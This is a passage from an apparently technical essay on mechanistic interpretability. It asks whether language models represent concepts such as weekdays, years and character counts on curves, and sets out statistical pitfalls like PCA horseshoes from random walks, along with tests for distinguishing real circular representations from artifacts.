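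This makes features on a curve hard to recognise as a group. Engels and colleagues had searched for circles by clustering dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions. But vectors that capture a flat subspace may be nearly perpendicular, and so may features for distant parts of the same curve. A more promising approach looks at which features are active together. The paper sets sᵢ to 1 when feature i is active and −1 when it is not, and fits the model

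p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where hᵢ accounts for how often each feature is active overall. A positive Jᵢⱼ means that two features tend to be active together, and a negative one that they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the others. Features with a strong link of either sign are likely to belong to the same shape.

This measure grouped features for colours, weekdays and temperatures much better than the directions of their vectors did, and so did a simpler measure based on how often features were active together. The test was small, with only three features per concept. A wider search recovered the temperature and colour groups and found a previously unknown curve for the amount of measurement error in scientific text. This kind of search may therefore find some of the irreducible features that the earlier search missed.

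### Separating straight and curved parts

A very short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight, and its direction is called the tangent. On a surface, the tangent directions at a point form a flat space. A local direction can therefore work near one point on a curve even when no single direction describes the whole curve. On a circle of radius 1, moving 0.1 units along the tangent ends only 0.005 units outside the circle, while moving 1 unit ends 0.41 units outside it.

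Mackey and colleagues use tangents to split an activation into straight and curved parts. If a concept has a fixed direction and varies only in strength, its possible activations lie on a ray from the origin. A small change in strength moves the activation along its own direction, so the activation lies entirely in the tangent space at that point. If the possible activations instead form a circle centred at the origin, the tangent is perpendicular to the activation, so none of the activation lies in the tangent space.

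Suppose an activation is (0.6, 0.8, 2), where the first two numbers give a position on a circle and the third gives the strength of an ordinary concept. The tangent directions at this point are (−0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Projecting the activation onto the space they span gives (0, 0, 2), which is the ordinary concept's part of the activation. The remainder, (0.6, 0.8, 0), is the position on the circle.

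The split worked almost perfectly in a small network that Mackey and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 53 and to copy a list of eight numbers. The network represented the addition on two circles. Keeping only the tangent part preserved copying but reduced addition accuracy to chance. Keeping only the remainder preserved addition but badly damaged copying.

In language models, the tangent part contained most of the readable information. Mackey and colleagues tested three models on six kinds of task using the J-lens, which estimates the words that an activation makes more likely. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the tangent part alone gave clearer results than the full activation on every task except poetry, where it did equally well. But on intermediate steps in arithmetic, the remainder did better than the full activation in OLMo-2-7B, and either part alone did worse than the full activation in LLaMA-3.2-3B.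 This fits the evidence for number circles in some models and for number lines in Qwen. The J-lens is a linear map, though, so it might miss information that a model extracts from a curve nonlinearly.

The method can also count a circular feature as straight. Engels and colleagues found that the weekday feature in GPT-2 varied in strength, making its shape closer to a cone than a circle. If the circular feature in the example could also vary in strength, (0.6, 0.8, 0) would be another tangent direction, and the tangent space would contain the whole activation. A large tangent part is therefore evidence that features scale with strength, but not that each has only one dimension.

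### Which disagreements can be tested

Whether the character count is one curve or ten features is mostly a matter of description. Both reproduce nearly the same activations, and Gurnee and colleagues call the two views dual. They found the features more useful for discovering the mechanism and the curve simpler for explaining it. Similarly, describing GPT-J's number representations as a helix or as a set of circles makes little difference to explaining how it adds.

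The choice matters if someone treats the ten features as independent, able to be active in any combination. A point on the curve activates only neighbouring features, so switching on the features for 20 and 120 characters together would produce an activation that doesn't correspond to any count. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* suggests that steering with single features is often unreliable because each one matches only a local stretch of the curve.

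Interventions can help test whether a model uses a single direction or a curve. If it uses only one direction, replacing the component along it should change the answer as much as replacing the whole activation. This is nearly true when Qwen makes comparisons, but not when GPT-J does addition, which depends on several circles. A set of local directions and a curve imply the same effects for small changes, and for large ones if the direction turns along the way. The implied effects differ only if someone keeps using one local direction far from where it was fitted.

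Whether a model rotates a curve also needs to be tested, because other algorithms can use the same activations. In Haiku, the weights of the attention heads are direct evidence of rotation. For addition in GPT-J, similar evidence would have to show neurons multiplying the coordinates of the two numbers, or doing something equivalent.

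## What non-monotonic behaviour shows

When a readout rises and then falls as a concept's value increases, it is tempting to conclude that the concept lies on a circle. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. As the concept's value increases, a readout rises and then falls.
2. A concept represented along a single dimension could not produce such a readout.
3. A circle is the only alternative to a single dimension.
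4. So the model represents the concept on a circle.

The third premise is false, and the other two hold only under conditions that a plot of the readout can't confirm.

### Testing the premises

When a concept has few values, a single turn in the readouts is often noise. Five readouts can come in 120 orders, and 28 of these (23%) either rise and then fall or fall and then rise. With seven readouts the share is only 2.5%, so one turn across the weekdays is much better evidence than one turn across ratings from one to five stars.

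The second premise is true in a simple case. Suppose the activation for a value x is c + f(x)v, where c and v are fixed vectors. The readout along any direction w is then w·c + f(x)(w·v). If f only rises as x increases, the readout can't switch between rising and falling for any w.

But f itself can rise and then fall along a single line. For example, a model might represent how comfortable a temperature is, and the readout would rise from freezing to mild and fall again towards scorching. Rescaling can also bend a straight line. The points (−2, 1), (−1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1) lie on a straight line, and their second coordinate is always 1. After each point is rescaled to length 1, the second coordinates are 0.45, 0.71, 1, 0.71 and 0.45. Transformers rescale activations before using them, so someone who records the rescaled version may see a rise and fall that the original activations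 don't have.

As for the third premise, many shapes other than a circle can produce a non-monotonic readout, and some of the explanations below don't involve a curve.

### Rival explanations

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| A circle | The highest and lowest values are neighbours |
| An open arc | The highest and lowest values are far apart, and another direction separates them |
| Two one-dimensional features | Some inputs change one feature without the other |
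| Two features on one axis | Deleting one direction removes both features |
| A confound at the extremes | The turn moves or disappears when researchers hold the confound constant |
| Saturation | The readout levels off, and no probe can rank the highest values |
| A response to steering | The turning point depends on which output one measures, and natural inputs may show no turn |

Product reviews could produce non-monotonic behaviour from two one-dimensional features. From one star to five, valence (how positive the review is) might run −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, while emotional intensity runs 2, 1, 0, 1, 2. Intensity then falls and rises across the ratings, and plotting it against valence gives a V. A shocked message that is neither positive nor negative would separate the two features, because it should land at (0, 2), well off the V. Rotating the V by 45 degrees gives another description, in which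 positivity and negativity are separate features that are never active together. Engels and colleagues would call that a mixture, so the V is reducible even though a review's valence determines its intensity exactly.

Two unrelated features can also share one axis. Suppose a network classifies a text as being about food if the readout along that axis is positive, and as mentioning a country if the readout is close to zero. As the readout goes from −2 to 2, the network's estimated probability that the text mentions a country rises and then falls. A linear probe for countries would score about 0.5, since texts that don't mention a country lie on both sides of those that do, but squaring the readout would recover the feature.

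A confound can make a readout reverse direction if it changes only near one end of the range. For example, a readout for age might drop above 99 because those ages have three digits. Writing the ages as words would test this. Saturation alone doesn't cause a fall, but a little noise on a plateau can look like one. In that case, repeating the measurement on new inputs should shift the peak.

Steering can make an output rise and then fall even if the concept's representation isn't curved. Adding αv moves an activation along a straight line whatever shape the concept has, and two neurons in later layers are enough to produce the rise and fall. If later layers compute max(0, α) − 2·max(0, α − 1), the result is 0 at α = 0, 1 at α = 1 and 0 again at α = 2. In the earlier example, the probability of "happy" rose and fell because of competition from "ecstatic", which doesn't require a curved representation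 either.

### Horseshoes from a simple gradient

Diaconis and colleagues give a simple model of how a left-right ordering becomes a horseshoe. Each member of a parliament has a position on a line, and each bill has a cut-point on that line. Members to the left of the cut-point vote one way and those to the right vote the other, so two members disagree on a bill only when its cut-point falls between them.

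Take five members and four bills, with one cut-point between each pair of neighbours. Finding the principal components of their votes gives:

| Member | Votes | Sum of votes | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (furthest left) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.97 | 0.44 |
| B | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | −0.60 | −0.17 |
| C | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | −0.54 |
| D | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 0.60 | −0.17 |
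| E (furthest right) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.44 |

The members differ only in their position on the line, yet the second component falls and then rises, and the five points form a horseshoe. They curve because the distance between two members is the square root of the number of bills they disagree on. Neighbours are 1 unit apart, but A and E, who disagree on all four bills, are only √4 = 2 units apart. On a straight line they would be 4 units apart.

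The direction (1, 1, 1, 1) still recovers every member's position exactly, because it sums that member's votes. A horseshoe can therefore have a perfect linear readout, and a turn in one component doesn't mean that every direction turns.

Diaconis and colleagues point out that scaling methods would recover the straight line given accurate distances between all pairs of points. The horseshoe appears when only the short distances are accurate. In their formula, the first component is sin(3.67(p − 0.5)) for positions p from 0 to 1, which peaks at p = 0.93 and ends about 3% lower. Their remark that the first component can be taken to be increasing, with only the second one turning, is therefore not quite true of the formula.

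The order of points along a horseshoe also needs an independent check before anyone names what it represents. In the voting data from 2005, two Republicans each took the liberal side on 3 of the 20 votes an advocacy group considered most important. But they never did so on the same vote, and the method ranked them 248th and 373rd of the 401 members. So the order reflects who votes with whom, which matches ideology closely but not exactly.

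### Waves from smooth data

Neuroscientists have met a similar problem with signals recorded over time. Dyer and Kording describe how Shinn (2023) obtained oscillating principal components from signals that did not oscillate. The signals only had to vary smoothly or be copies of one brief signal shifted in time.

A random walk shows how little structure this takes. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a point that takes n random steps in a space with many more than n dimensions. They proved that, for long walks, its position after t steps along the kth principal component is proportional to

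cos(πkt/n),

and that this component accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance. That is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. The first goes steadily one way, the second turns once and the third turns twice. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely.

The horseshoe and these waves have the same cause. In a space with many dimensions, random steps are almost perpendicular to each other, just as each bill in the voting example changes a separate number. A random walk of five points would therefore give nearly the same two components as the five members, up to scale.

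Choosing which components to plot makes the problem worse. If you plot the second component of a random walk against the third, the points one-sixth and five-sixths of the way along coincide, and the points between them form a closed loop. Engels and colleagues usually plotted the second and third components. Their interventions on weekdays make it very unlikely that the weekday circle is an artifact of plotting. But they did not intervene on the years of the twentieth century, so the "circle" they report for those years could easily be an open arc.

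Shifts in time can also make a one-dimensional signal look multi-dimensional. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all carry one bell-shaped signal z(t), recorded in different sessions with slightly different timing. A neuron with strength a and a small shift τ has the response

a·z(t + τ) ≈ a·z(t) + aτ·z′(t).

The second term adds a component shaped like the slope of the signal, which is positive as the signal rises and negative as it falls. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* shows that random shifts are enough to produce a horseshoe in the first two components. This is less of a worry for language models because all the numbers in an activation come from the same run.

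The points in these examples do lie on the curves, but that doesn't mean the underlying quantity oscillates or returns to its starting point.

### The curve of years in GPT-2

An orderly curve in a model may also have little to do with what the model computes. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave the smallest GPT-2 model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". For this example, the score was the total probability of two-digit endings above 32 minus that of endings up to 32. The average score was 81.7%, on a scale from −100% to 100%.

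They then plotted the first two principal components of the activations at the last token, for start years ending in 02 to 98. The years lay in order along a curve in the input to the MLPs that make the comparison. Engels and colleagues describe this curve as a U. The same order appeared in the output of an attention head that feeds those MLPs, but not in that of an irrelevant head from the same layer. GPT-2's embeddings of the two-digit tokens already had this order, except that 02 to 09 formed a separate group, perhaps because of the leading zero.

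Removing the plotted dimensions changed the score very little. Hanna and colleagues also applied LEACE, a method for removing the information that a linear probe could extract, to the attention heads' output. The score fell by only 17 points, to 64.7%. They wrote that they "struggle to prove this causally", and Engels and colleagues later summarised the result as showing that the U-shaped curve is not causal. That is slightly too strong, because the fall is not negligible and the model may hold the same information elsewhere. But if the comparison depended mainly on the curve, removing it should have lowered the score much more.

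The model does depend on the start year. When Hanna and colleagues replaced the activations of the relevant heads and MLPs with those from sentences whose start year ended in 01, the score dropped to −36.6%. The year may reach the MLPs as a label instead of a position on the curve. The heads' output favoured the start year over every other token, and the MLPs could then look up which years come later. Hanna and colleagues consider such a lookup table possible. If LEACE treated the year as a single number, it would have removed one direction and left most of these labels in place.

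### A sequence of tests

The simplest test for a ring is to compare the distance between the first and last values with the distance between neighbours, using full activations rather than a two-dimensional plot. On an evenly spaced ring, the two distances are equal. In a random walk through seven points, the ends are typically √6 ≈ 2.4 times as far apart as neighbours. Values on opposite sides must also be further apart than neighbours, because seven unrelated labels at right angles to one another would all be equally distant and would pass the first comparison. On the weekday heptagon, Monday is 0.87 from Sunday and 1.95 from Thursday. Passing both checks doesn't show why the ends meet. The first and last values might share a confound, such as being rare words, and a random walk that has to return to its starting point also forms a ring.

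The next test is whether a second coordinate separates values that have the same readout on the first. Tuesday and Sunday have the same readout on the heptagon's first axis but different readouts on its second. If no second coordinate separates a concept's values, they may lie on a single line where different values share the same point, as with comfortable temperatures.

Researchers should fix the second coordinate before looking at the pair in question. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can usually split up to 4,097 points into any two groups, so separating two words with a newly fitted probe is not evidence of a second coordinate. A stricter test fits the plane to the other five days, then predicts where Tuesday and Sunday will fall. Passing this test rules out a single folded line but does not distinguish an arc from two separate features.

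The result should then hold in new contexts, which researchers can test by fitting the plane to one kind of sentence and applying it unchanged to another. This test can expose a confound in the original sentences, but not one that accompanies the concept everywhere. The result should also differ from what the same analysis, including any choice of components, produces on smooth random walks with as many points as the concept has values. An open random walk has about four times as much variance in its first component as in its second, while a ring has equal variance in both.

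A control should match the real data in everything except the structure under test. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* compares apparent rotations in simulated neurons with rotations in two kinds of permuted data, one of which preserves the original covariance. If the real data show the structure more strongly than the control does, that rules out only the process that generated the control. If they don't, the curve may still be present, but its shape is not evidence of anything beyond smoothness.

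The last test is whether moving an activation round the proposed circle moves the output through the days of the week in order. The step from Sunday to Monday should work like any other, which distinguishes a circle from a curve with two ends. This is the only test in the sequence that involves the model's behaviour. But the output can change in order even if the model treats each point as a separate label, so passing the test doesn't show that the model computes by rotation.

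A failed intervention is also ambiguous, because another copy of the information may keep the answer unchanged, or the intervention may be too weak. When Feucht and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along its number circles, they had to multiply the natural radius by ten. They suggest that these circles alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

### Weekdays, years and a steering curve

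| Test | Weekdays | Years from 1700 to 2020 | Steering of birth years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the ends meet? | Yes | No | No, the path is straight |
| Does a second coordinate separate confused values? | Yes | Yes | Not applicable |
| Does the shape survive new contexts? | Yes | Yes, across several models | Unclear |
| Does it differ from smooth random data? | Not from a closed random walk | Not from a walk with matching correlations | Not applicable |
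| Does moving round it change the output in order? | Yes | Unclear | No circle to move round |

The evidence that weekdays need two dimensions is good, mostly because of the interventions. Engels and colleagues searched an autoencoder and found a plane that arranged the days in a circle, even in prompts the search had not used. Placing the activation at different angles in this plane changed the model's answer. The circle alone would have been much weaker evidence, since any smooth quantity that repeats every seven steps could produce one. These tests don't show whether the circle is continuous. Gupta and colleagues found seven isolated states at the corners of a heptagon, which would pass all the same tests.

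Historical years fail the first test, which rules out a circle. Under Karkada and colleagues' theory, with a width of 1, the activations for 1700 and 2020 would be about 12 times as far apart as those for neighbouring years. The leading component can still reverse direction before the end of the scale, so a researcher who saw only that component might mistake the arc for a circle.

A random control can reproduce the whole predicted arc. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied a random walk pulled back towards a central point. Once the walk settles, the correlation between two of its positions falls exponentially with the number of steps between them, which is the pattern Karkada and colleagues assume for years. The walk and the years then have matching dot products, so their principal components must match too. The arc is therefore good evidence that nearby years have similar activations,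 but no evidence that the model uses the arc. The GPT-2 experiment gives some reason to doubt that the model uses it, although that experiment covered only two-digit years in one small model.

The steering curve comes from Heinzerling and Inui, whose model output birth years that fell, rose and fell again as steering grew stronger. The steered activations lie on a straight line by construction, so the first two tests cannot show how the model represents birth years. That would require recording unsteered activations for people born across those centuries. If these activations lie along the steering direction in the right order, the reversal probably comes from how later layers respond. If they lie on an arc, steering in a straight line moved the activation off the arc, which could also have caused the reversal.
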